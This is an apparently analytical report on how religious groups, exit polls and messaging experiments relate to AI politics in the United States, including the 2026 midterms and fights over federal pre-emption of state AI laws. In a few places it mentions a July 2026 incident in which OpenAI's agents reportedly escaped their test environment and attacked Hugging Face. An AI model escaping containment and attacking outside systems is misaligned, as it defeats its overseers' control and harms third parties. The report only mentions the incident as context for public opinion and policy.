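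The exit polls give little support to the view, which an Amundi Investment Institute analyst gave Reuters, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. In ABC's data, 43% of House voters said they were voting to oppose Trump and 16% to support him, according to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*. About eight in ten said inflation had caused their family moderate or severe hardship in the past year.

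In the CNN data, 65% of Democratic voters thought AI would mostly hurt society, but about half didn't think either party could handle it better than the other, according to Scripps News. Voters who see neither party as better on AI may be very worried about it and still have no reason to change their vote.

### The smaller white evangelical vote

White evangelicals made up 17% of voters in the 2026 midterms, down from 23% in 2024 and 24% in 2022, according to Axios' *Religious “nones” shatter white evangelical dominance at the polls* (2026). Evangelical leaders had spent the eighteen months before the election warning about AI while Trump dismissed the danger. The timing could lead someone to conclude that evangelicals worried about AI had abandoned him.

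But the white evangelicals who voted hardly changed sides. In ABC News' table, 82% of them voted for Republican House candidates and 16% for Democrats. Different accounts give the equivalent Republican figure for 2024 as 82% or 84%, and Mesa reports that 79% backed Trump in Fox News' survey that year. Republican support may therefore have fallen by up to two points or risen by up to three. If there was a revolt, it must have consisted of white evangelicals not voting.

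Republicans won the votes of 82% of white evangelicals and 36% of all other voters, 62% of whom backed Democrats. If those rates hold, each percentage point of the electorate that shifts from white evangelicals to other voters would lower the Republican share of the vote by 0.46 points. A six-point fall in the white evangelical share of the electorate would lower it by about 2.8 points.

The table below applies the formula to three possible sizes of the white evangelical vote. The middle row uses the 21% that Fox News found in its 2024 survey, as reported by Mesa.

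| White evangelical share of voters | Republican vote | Democratic vote | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (2026) | 43.8% | 54.2% | 10.4 points |
| 21% (Fox, 2024) | 45.7% | 52.3% | 6.7 points |
| 23% (NBC, 2024) | 46.6% | 51.4% | 4.8 points |

So Republicans would have lost the national House vote even if white evangelicals had been as large a part of the electorate as in 2024, though the party might have kept some close seats. The figures by sex in ABC News' *National Exit Poll* imply that Republicans won about 51% of the House vote in 2024, so their share fell by about seven points in two years. The smaller evangelical vote accounts for at most 2.8 of those points, and about four came from other voters moving towards the Democrats.

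Even 2.8 points may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the missing evangelicals would have voted like those who turned out. People who stay home are often less enthusiastic about their party. If only 60% of the missing evangelicals would have voted Republican, the party lost about 1.4 points because they stayed home.

### Why the fall cannot be credited to AI

Part of the six-point fall may not be real, because the pollster changed. *2026 United States elections* on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that through 2024, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC used one election survey while the Associated Press and Fox used another. In 2026 all six switched to SSRS. The two earlier surveys differed by two points on the size of the white evangelical vote in the same election, so a change of method could easily account for some of the fall.

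Another part is probably the long decline in white evangelical Protestants, who fell from 23% of American adults in 2006 to 13% in 2025, according to PRRI figures also reported by Axios. That is about half a point a year, so it might explain one point of the fall since 2024. The comparison is rough because PRRI defines the group differently from the exit poll, which counts anyone who is white and calls themselves evangelical or born-again.

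Turnout could explain the rest. The headline of a commentary published by the conservative Family Research Council, *Half of Evangelicals Stayed Home in GOP Election Rout* (Arnold, 2026), blames evangelicals who didn't vote. For turnout alone to reduce their share from 23% to 17%, the number of white evangelical voters would have had to fall by nearly a third relative to everyone else, which would be a remarkable drop. Evangelicals may instead have voted at a normal rate for a midterm while an unusual number of other people turned out to oppose Trump. Exit pollsters interview only people who vote, so they can't ask nonvoters why they stayed home.

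Even if many evangelicals did stay home in protest, they had plenty of reasons besides AI. Prices were high, the country was at war with Iran, and Trump's approval among white evangelicals had dropped from 78% in early 2025 to 58% before the election. To attribute any of the protest to AI, a researcher would need to survey evangelicals who didn't vote, asking about AI and their reasons for not voting, and ideally have the same people's answers from before the leaders' warnings began.

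The exit poll found that white evangelicals made up a smaller share of voters and that many voters cared about data centres, but these results don't show that evangelicals cared about data centres. The two groups may hardly overlap, and in theory every voter who called data centres crucial could have been a nonevangelical. The published tables mostly compare each answer with the House vote. To find out whether evangelicals were more worried than other people, an analyst would have to compare individual voters' answers on religion with their answers on AI, and then control for party, age and education.

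### Catholics and people with no religion

Catholics shifted further toward Democrats than evangelicals did. They gave Trump 55% of their votes in 2024 but split almost evenly in the 2026 midterms. The Dialog's *Exit polls show Catholic voters shift toward Democrats in 2026 midterm elections* (2026) gives NBC's initial figures as 50% Democratic and 49% Republican, while ABC's table of 4 November puts Republicans ahead by 50% to 48%. The Catholics' leader, Pope Leo, has also said more about AI than the leaders of other American Christians, and he published his encyclical less than six months before the midterms.

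That timing is weak evidence that the encyclical changed votes. Analysts who spoke to the Catholic news service OSV News before the election pointed to Trump's immigration policies, which Catholic leaders had criticised, and to his attacks on the pope. Michael Moreland of Villanova University said some voters were worried about "perceived cruelty in immigration enforcement". Catholics angered by Trump's attacks on Leo may not have read the pope's teaching on AI. Burge adds that Catholics switch parties more readily than evangelicals do, so their shift needs less explanation.

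People with no religion made one of the largest shifts towards Democrats. According to Axios, their share of the electorate rose from 24% to 27%, and their support for Democrats rose from 70% to 78%. If worry about AI pushed some voters towards Democrats, it may have done so most among people who don't go to church. They would have heard about AI from the news, employers or campaigns against data centres, so their votes could be explained without the influence of sermons.

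## What experiments show about religious and catastrophic messages

If churchgoers who hear sermons about AI turn out to want stricter laws, the sermons may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen a church that already shared their worries. A poll can't separate these explanations, but an experiment with random assignment can. Researchers compare people who read a message (the treated group) with people who didn't (the control group), and estimate its effect by subtraction:

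effect = average answer in the treated group − average answer in the control group

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people read a bishop's appeal for AI licensing and another 1,000 read nothing. If 56% of the first group and 53% of the second support a licensing law, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance creates a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so the appeal may have raised support by as much as 7 points or lowered it by 1.

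Testing whether the appeal works better on believers is harder than testing whether it works overall, because researchers have to compare its effect on believers with its effect on everyone else. If half the sample is religious, the margin of error for that comparison is twice as wide as for the overall effect.

### Religious messages

No published experiment appears to have tested whether religious wording or a religious messenger changes support for AI policy. A good experiment would need at least three groups: one that reads a religious case for a law, one that reads a secular case with the same content, and one that reads nothing. Without the secular group, researchers couldn't tell whether a change in support came from the religious framing or from the argument itself.

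Researchers have run many experiments with religious messages on other political questions. In *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, Sarkar and Coppock (2026) reanalysed the original data from 43 studies using the same statistical methods. On average, a religious message moved the targeted attitude by 1 percentage point compared with no message or an unrelated one. It also moved the attitude 1 point more than a similar secular message did, and an endorsement by a religious leader had a 1-point effect. None of these averages clearly differs from zero. Religious people did not respond more strongly than others.

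Estimates for religious messages varied widely around the average, from a 14-point loss to a 31-point gain. Much of that variation is due to chance, but Sarkar and Coppock estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of religious messages have effects between −3 and +5 points. So a particular sermon on AI might work well, but a campaigner has little reason to expect that, even with a famous pastor.

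Effects this small are also difficult to detect. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a 1-point change in support for a law, researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group. A typical survey experiment on AI, with 2,000 respondents, would probably miss a change that small. If one did find a big effect, researchers should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

AI could be an exception, because many people haven't settled their views on it. Sarkar and Coppock explain that a message can change an attitude by introducing a new consideration or giving more weight to an old one. A Baptist who has thought of AI only as a threat to his job may never have considered what it implies about the image of God. But a secular argument could be just as new to him, so novelty alone wouldn't give the religious message an advantage.

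What a religious message says about God may matter as well. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* randomly assigned over 3,300 American adults to read one of two invented articles or no article. One article claimed that religious scholars agree God controls the earth's future, and the other claimed they agree that humans do. The first reduced concern about climate change. Billet's survey couldn't show that beliefs about God's role caused people's attitudes, but this experiment shows that a message about God's role can change them.

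The same message might reduce concern about AI. Southern Baptist ministers who repeat the Brentwood Statement's assurance that nothing will surprise God could unintentionally make their congregations less worried about superintelligence. This is a guess, and the message may work differently for AI because people may think a chatbot company is easier to control than the weather.

### What a pope can change

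The nearest precedent for Leo's encyclical is *Laudato si'*, which Francis published in June 2015. In a 2016 paper in *Climatic Change*, Nan Li and colleagues used national surveys of Americans from before and after its release. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics faced conflicting views from their pope and their political allies, and those who knew of the encyclical tended to consider the pope less credible on climate change.

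Li's team couldn't randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical. Conservatives who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard of it, and they may already have rejected climate science. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues used random assignment and reported in 2017 that a brief exposure to Pope Francis strengthened people's belief that climate change is a moral issue. The two studies don't contradict each other, because someone can hold that belief and still oppose every climate bill.

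Pope Leo faces a similar risk with AI. A conservative Catholic who hears him warn about AI and hears Trump call the danger a hoax has to discount one of them, and may discount Leo on the grounds that popes know little about computers.

To measure what the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* changed, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after Leo signed it in May 2026. ACS Technologies, which sells church-management software, surveyed people that March, so the encyclical can't have caused the views they reported. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) presents the results as a sign that many Catholics "already share" Leo's conviction that AI should serve humanity rather than replace it.

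The survey would be more useful if the company repeated it with both Catholics and non-Catholics. Everyone's opinion of AI may have shifted after the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the best estimate of the encyclical's effect would be the change among Catholics minus the change among non-Catholics. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### Warnings of catastrophe

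Researchers have tested secular warnings about AI directly, partly to see whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Benjamin Jensen of CSIS claims it distracts lawmakers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. All were Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

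The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment, which found no drop at all, is a better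 reason to dismiss the result than that narrow miss.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems. The qualifier is appropriate because the experiments measured what ordinary people believe after reading headlines. Jensen's complaint is about how legislators and foundations spend their time and money, so it could still be true.

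People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Geoffrey Miller seems to have noticed the same thing, and he spent most of his speech to conservatives on jobs, marriage and religion.

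The attack on Hugging Face may have made an AI catastrophe easier to imagine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

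That may be right, but the firm didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The summary doesn't give the sample size or identify who paid for the research. It describes the opposing, optimistic script as full of weak arguments, so a script written by the AI industry might have done better.

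More surprisingly, participants in July supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. If this holds for conservatives at large, campaigners may not need to convince them that AI could end humanity.

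In August, Engagious also tested the message that AI is "dehumanizing", which is close to what religious leaders say. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think this was happening to them. The new message did much better, slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives. That is some evidence against the idea that talk of human dignity appeals especially to the right, though a few focus groups can't settle the matter.

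A larger experiment varied the policies rather than the messages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, pairs of invented proposals with randomly chosen features. People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. Left–right ideology did not affect this preference. People who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly, but the experiment did not assign that perception, so a message that frightens people won't necessarily make them want stricter rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, which gives little reason to expect public pressure for a treaty.

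Messages can also reduce support for regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that presenting AI's effect on the environment as positive lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. A church campaign would have to compete with such messages, and technology companies can afford to repeat theirs far more often than a church can.

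### Faith and trust in machines

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported from eight experiments with 2,462 participants that people who had been thinking about God were more open to AI's recommendations on matters such as films, investments, dental treatment and romantic partners. In one experiment, they asked people to write about what God meant to them. In another, they played religious or secular music in a dentist's waiting room. If faith made people fear AI, reminders of God should have had the opposite effect.

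In Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, Cutright attributes the effect to thoughts of God making people feel small and fallible, which weakens their preference for human advice over a machine's. She added that people still didn't prefer the machine, but their choices moved closer to 50/50. The same humility could lead someone to doubt that humans can control a superintelligence. So even if the finding is correct, a believer could take an AI's advice about fillings and still want governments to ban more powerful systems.

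The finding may be wrong, however. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* and found no statistically significant effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists correlations of 0.03 or less. A correlation of 0.03 means thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's reliance on AI.

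Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments, so the result from the dentist's waiting room hasn't been retested. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, responded that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. Both are plausible, but testing them requires a new experiment designed for that purpose. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* retested another finding, that reminders of God make people take more risks, with 1,104 people and also failed to replicate it.

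Surveys nevertheless suggest that many religious people are open to AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, surveyed 695 Americans. More religious respondents asked chatbots for moral advice more often, mainly because they sought moral advice more often in general, including from sources unrelated to religion or AI. Elder Gong's warning that AI cannot replace revelation therefore seems apt, since the believers most used to seeking guidance may be the most likely to ask a machine for it.

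Other surveys conflict on how religiosity relates to attitudes toward AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a study of Polish university students in which the strongly religious were more likely to fear AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, links religiosity to more trust in AI. Fear and trust aren't exact opposites, so both results could be right.

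AI may also affect faith. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) found that religion lost importance faster between 2006 and 2019 in countries with many industrial robots, by about 3% a decade. In New Zealand, people whose jobs involved more AI were less likely to believe in God. But the researchers used the importance of programming in a job as a stand-in for AI, and few programmers worked on AI for most of the study period, 2009 to 2020. Part of the result may therefore reflect what kind of person becomes a programmer.

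Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. Participants then rated how far each advance raised or lowered their religious conviction. Ratings were 0.71 points lower for AI, and the gap was wider among religious people. The ratings measure how believers think AI affects their faith when they read about it, which could differ from its effect on whether they still pray a year later.

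In a supplementary study, the same researchers found that religious people were less favourable to automation than nonreligious people, even after controlling for their views of science. They suggest that believers may feel more threatened by it. If automation does draw people away from religion, the practising Christians who told Barna they feared this may be partly right, and clergy have a reason to oppose AI even if it never escapes human control.

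## How faith groups have acted on AI law

Since 2025, American faith groups have lobbied on AI mainly to stop the federal government from overriding state laws (pre-emption). Congress has not passed the measures they opposed, but that alone doesn't show that they influenced the outcome. To assess their influence, a researcher would need to know who acted, before which decision and through which channel, and then estimate what would have happened without them. Letters and news reports usually show the first three, but the estimate takes judgment, because a proposal with dozens of opponents would probably fail even if one of them had said nothing.

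### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, usually called the moratorium, to Trump's bill of tax and spending cuts. Many technology companies supported it because they didn't want to follow different rules in every state. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal money to satisfy Senate limits on what a budget bill may contain. Only states that held back from regulating AI would get subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

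On 23 June the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose the moratorium. Fourteen people and one organisation signed, including Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, the imam Abdullah Antepli and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They argued that people close to a community usually know best what it needs, and that a ban would shut religious groups and local lawmakers out of decisions about AI in schools, courts, hospitals and homes. They called the threat to broadband money "coercion".

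The signatories wanted protection for children online, for people whose images are used in AI pornography, and for workers subject to opaque algorithms. They did not warn about extinction or uncontrollable machines. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," they wrote. Some may still have feared superintelligence, since Kim signed the call to prohibit it four months later. The moratorium threatened state laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risks, so someone worried about extinction also had a reason to sign.

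A group of influential Catholic bishops also sent Congress recommendations on AI in June 2025, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, a report for TIME magazine (Chow, 2025).

### Why the Senate removed it

On 1 July 2025, eight days after the coalition's letter, the Senate voted 99–1 to take the moratorium out of the bill. The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report for The Verge, Nguyen explains that four Republican votes were enough if every Democrat opposed the moratorium. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed it. Once Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Susan Collins of Maine joined them, other Republicans had little to gain by defending it. The best evidence of religious influence would therefore show that a faith group had persuaded one of those four senators to oppose the moratorium.

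Blackburn is the most important of the four because she changed her mind twice. She first opposed the moratorium, then spent the last weekend of June negotiating a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws. That Monday evening, she abandoned the deal and filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out.

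Blackburn's reversal has at least three explanations, and none involves clergy. She said the wording had problems. Critics had noticed that the compromise would still have blocked state laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which could have included the laws it supposedly exempted. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gives much of the credit to the advocacy groups that pointed out this loophole and warned that Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists.

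Other people credit Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer. They spent that Monday attacking the compromise on War Room, and Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she withdrew. Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. He also asked Trump's advisers to keep the president out of the dispute, and Trump made no statement before the vote. Republican staff and lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the result, and an official at the Future of Life Institute broadly agreed. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

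Several other groups had been pressing Congress for weeks. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The governors had an obvious interest in keeping their powers. Their leader, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had been Trump's press secretary, so Republicans could follow her without seeming disloyal. The music industry wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* describes the vote as a victory for the creative groups that had campaigned against the ban.

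Child-safety groups and bereaved parents also campaigned. One parent, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She told Congress that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with no accountability. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn named legislators, parents and Tennessee's creative community, but not churches, as her allies against the technology companies.

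Journalists have given faith groups at most a small role in the moratorium's defeat. Axios includes "faith-based organizations" in a long list of opponents. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits governors, lawmakers, think tanks, children's safety groups and Davis, but leaves out faith groups. Senators would very probably have removed the moratorium even without the coalition's letter.

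Religion may still have had an effect through other people. Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome who teaches about the dangers of AI companions, has offered counsel to Garcia, according to Chow. Many of the governors, parents and War Room listeners were presumably believers too. Their faith could have shaped what they asked for, but nobody has measured whether it did.

Fear of human extinction had even less visible effect than the clergy did. A commentator quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was glad the moratorium had failed but said hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan had publicly raised catastrophic risk. The commentator presumed such worries had mattered in the background.

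### The Faith Family Technology Network

The most specific claims of religious influence concern the Faith Family Technology Network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders of many faiths. Michael Toscano, a Catholic who works at the Institute for Family Studies, runs it with Brad Littlejohn. Chow reports that in 2025 its members wrote and circulated faith leaders' letters against pre-emption and communicated privately with the War Room team. A working group from the network shaped the final text of Hawley's bill on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

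In Nguyen's account, Bannon thought the moratorium question was settled until Davis phoned him at eight that Monday morning and asked to take over the first hour of War Room. Davis therefore prompted the broadcast that people credit with the victory, though the network may have helped turn War Room against the moratorium earlier. That earlier contact could matter a great deal if the show decided the moratorium's fate. A researcher would want to see the network's dated messages to Bannon's team.

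The claim about Hawley's bill is easier to check, because anyone with the drafts could see what the working group changed. Chow cites nobody outside the network to support the claim. Hawley was already calling for standards to protect children from chatbots in September 2025, so he would probably have introduced some bill without the group's help. The group may still have made the bill stricter or clearer. Hawley's interest in its advice also shows that religious experts can influence a senator even if he doesn't fear religious voters.

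Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a secular group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress who are guided by their faith, especially on the right. His claim is plausible, but ARI publicises these leaders' letters and benefits if senators think the leaders speak for many voters.

### Pre-emption after July 2025

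Republicans tried again within months to pre-empt state AI laws. In November Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and House Republicans considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025)). On 24 November, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to add it. ARI issued their press release, *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* (MacKenzie), which quotes a passage almost identical to one in the June letter.

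The coalition had grown and now ranged from the Jewish Earth Alliance to Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group. But the same other groups were also opposing pre-emption again. Attorneys general sent a letter, and 280 state lawmakers sent theirs on the same day as the faith leaders. The lawmakers included 103 Republicans, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 state lawmakers urge opposition to AI law preemption in the NDAA*. Congress again passed no pre-emption law, but the faith leaders again seem unlikely to have made the difference.

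Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order on 11 December. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of their broadband money. Faith leaders had called that kind of pressure coercion in June. They had helped defend state laws in Congress, but they had no comparable way to stop a president from acting alone.

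The table lists the main attempts so far. The later entries come mostly from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Pre-emption in the defence bill | Congress did not enact it |
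| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | It remains an order, without the force of a statute |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | The commission has asked for comments on a draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | A sponsor is rewriting it |

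Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company serving the whole country may face 50 definitions of an AI product, and that small companies can least afford the lawyers. Faith leaders rarely answer this argument. In January 2026 a coalition organised by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market campaign group, asked for a temporary override of state laws to give Congress time to write a balanced national law. The June letter also supports "a strong federal framework", so part of the disagreement is over what should happen until one exists.

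The FRONTIER Act could narrow the dispute. An early draft proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July covers only companies that train very large models, using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave states free to protect minors. Most of what the faith leaders asked for in 2025 would therefore survive, but states could not require tougher audits to prevent loss of control.

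The midterms changed the bill's prospects. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed turning the clause into "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would stand. Three days later, the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The faith leaders' position is now close to that of the governors and the incoming House majority, so it will be even harder to tell what their lobbying adds.

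### The superintelligence statement and the Sanders–Casar bill

In the fight over pre-emption, faith leaders could try to influence a decision that Congress was about to make, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was not aimed at any pending decision. Its proposed prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in", in the wording quoted by Transformer.

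Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti were among the religious signatories. The statement was not addressed to a legislature and no vote was due, so nobody can apply the full test for influence to it. It could still have made a ban more respectable, because a Republican senator may find the idea less alarming from one of Trump's evangelical advisers than from Bernie Sanders alone.

Sanders announced his bill with Greg Casar at the Pro-Human Assembly eleven months later. The statement may have helped lead to the bill, but the July attack by OpenAI's agents and the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown explain its timing better.

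The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would presumably veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for a ban, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Evangelical leaders could be more useful in winning those votes than they were in the fight over the moratorium, since most white evangelicals vote Republican and few other supporters of a ban have much influence in that party.

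Religious leaders from several denominations attended the assembly, but WKAR's report doesn't name any who endorsed the bill. Signing the October 2025 statement shouldn't count as endorsing the bill either, because the statement would let companies build superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban. A religious signatory may also be reluctant to support a bill that comes from the left.

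Some conservatives who want AI laws worry that the issue is becoming partisan. The podcaster Liron Shapira told Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI that Democrats were making it so by using it to fight Trump. Steinhauser replied that the movement was still bipartisan and pointed to Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and to Hawley, who has sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal (Shapira). Steinhauser thinks Republicans are moving more slowly but will come to see men like DeSantis and Hawley as "prophets" of the party.

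In May 2026, when Bannon and his allies asked for tests of powerful AI models, many people in Washington thought President Trump was certain to sign an executive order on AI. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that he decided not to sign it. He has therefore already disappointed Bannon's wing of his party once. Fortune also says that many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of false god. If so, their suspicion influenced Trump less than the appeals of the people who build AI.

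### Utah

Utah, where the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has its headquarters, seems like a place where faith could shape AI law. Under a bill that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed in 2026, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, file reports on incidents and protect whistleblowers on their staff. These measures address loss of control more directly than most of faith leaders' requests to Congress. Employees are often the first to see a system go wrong, and the public would learn about incidents from the reports.

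According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. He thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But he objects to a three-year federal override of state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

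Keith's report doesn't connect any religious group with Fiefia's AI safety bill in Utah. A faith-informed AI initiative called Organized Intelligence was active in the state at the time, and Elder Gerrit Gong had been calling for AI that respects moral values. If the bill passes next year, crediting religious concern would require evidence that a church or faith group had asked for it, and that legislators who had been unwilling in 2026 changed their minds as a result.

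### Who built the alliance

The Future of Life Institute has done more than any other secular group to bring religious leaders into the debate. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* describes its main grant programme for them. Applicants had until 2 February 2026 to request between $30,000 and $300,000, and the institute capped the programme at $1.5 million. It lists 16 funded projects, so the average grant was under $94,000 if it kept to the cap.

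The recipients are more varied than the American Christians who dominate the news. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration on Islamic principles for AI. A project in India will seek a consensus statement reflecting Hindu views, and a Reform Jewish project will inform rabbis about AI. Other projects work with Muslims in Pakistan, with Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa, and with Orthodox scholars from several national churches. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, will discuss AI in a podcast and at its conferences.

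Each applicant had to name "red lines", uses of AI that it would never accept. The institute let applicants choose their own but offered examples, including one from the evangelicals' letter to Trump, which opposed machines that nobody knows how to control. It also suggested topics, including extinction, the dignity of work, religious liberty, and what it calls a race to create AI gods. Some recipients have chosen their own focus. A Wheaton College project, for instance, will teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of "social AI", which people could face even if engineers solved the control problem.

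The Future of Life Institute had funded religious work before this programme. Its *2025 Grants* includes support for Organized Intelligence in Utah and for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and family life. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute added a common platform, the 33 principles of its "pro-human" movement. They call for human control and corporate accountability, and for people to keep their agency and liberty. A rabbi, a union organiser and a conservative broadcaster could all support these principles without agreeing on whether superintelligence should ever exist.

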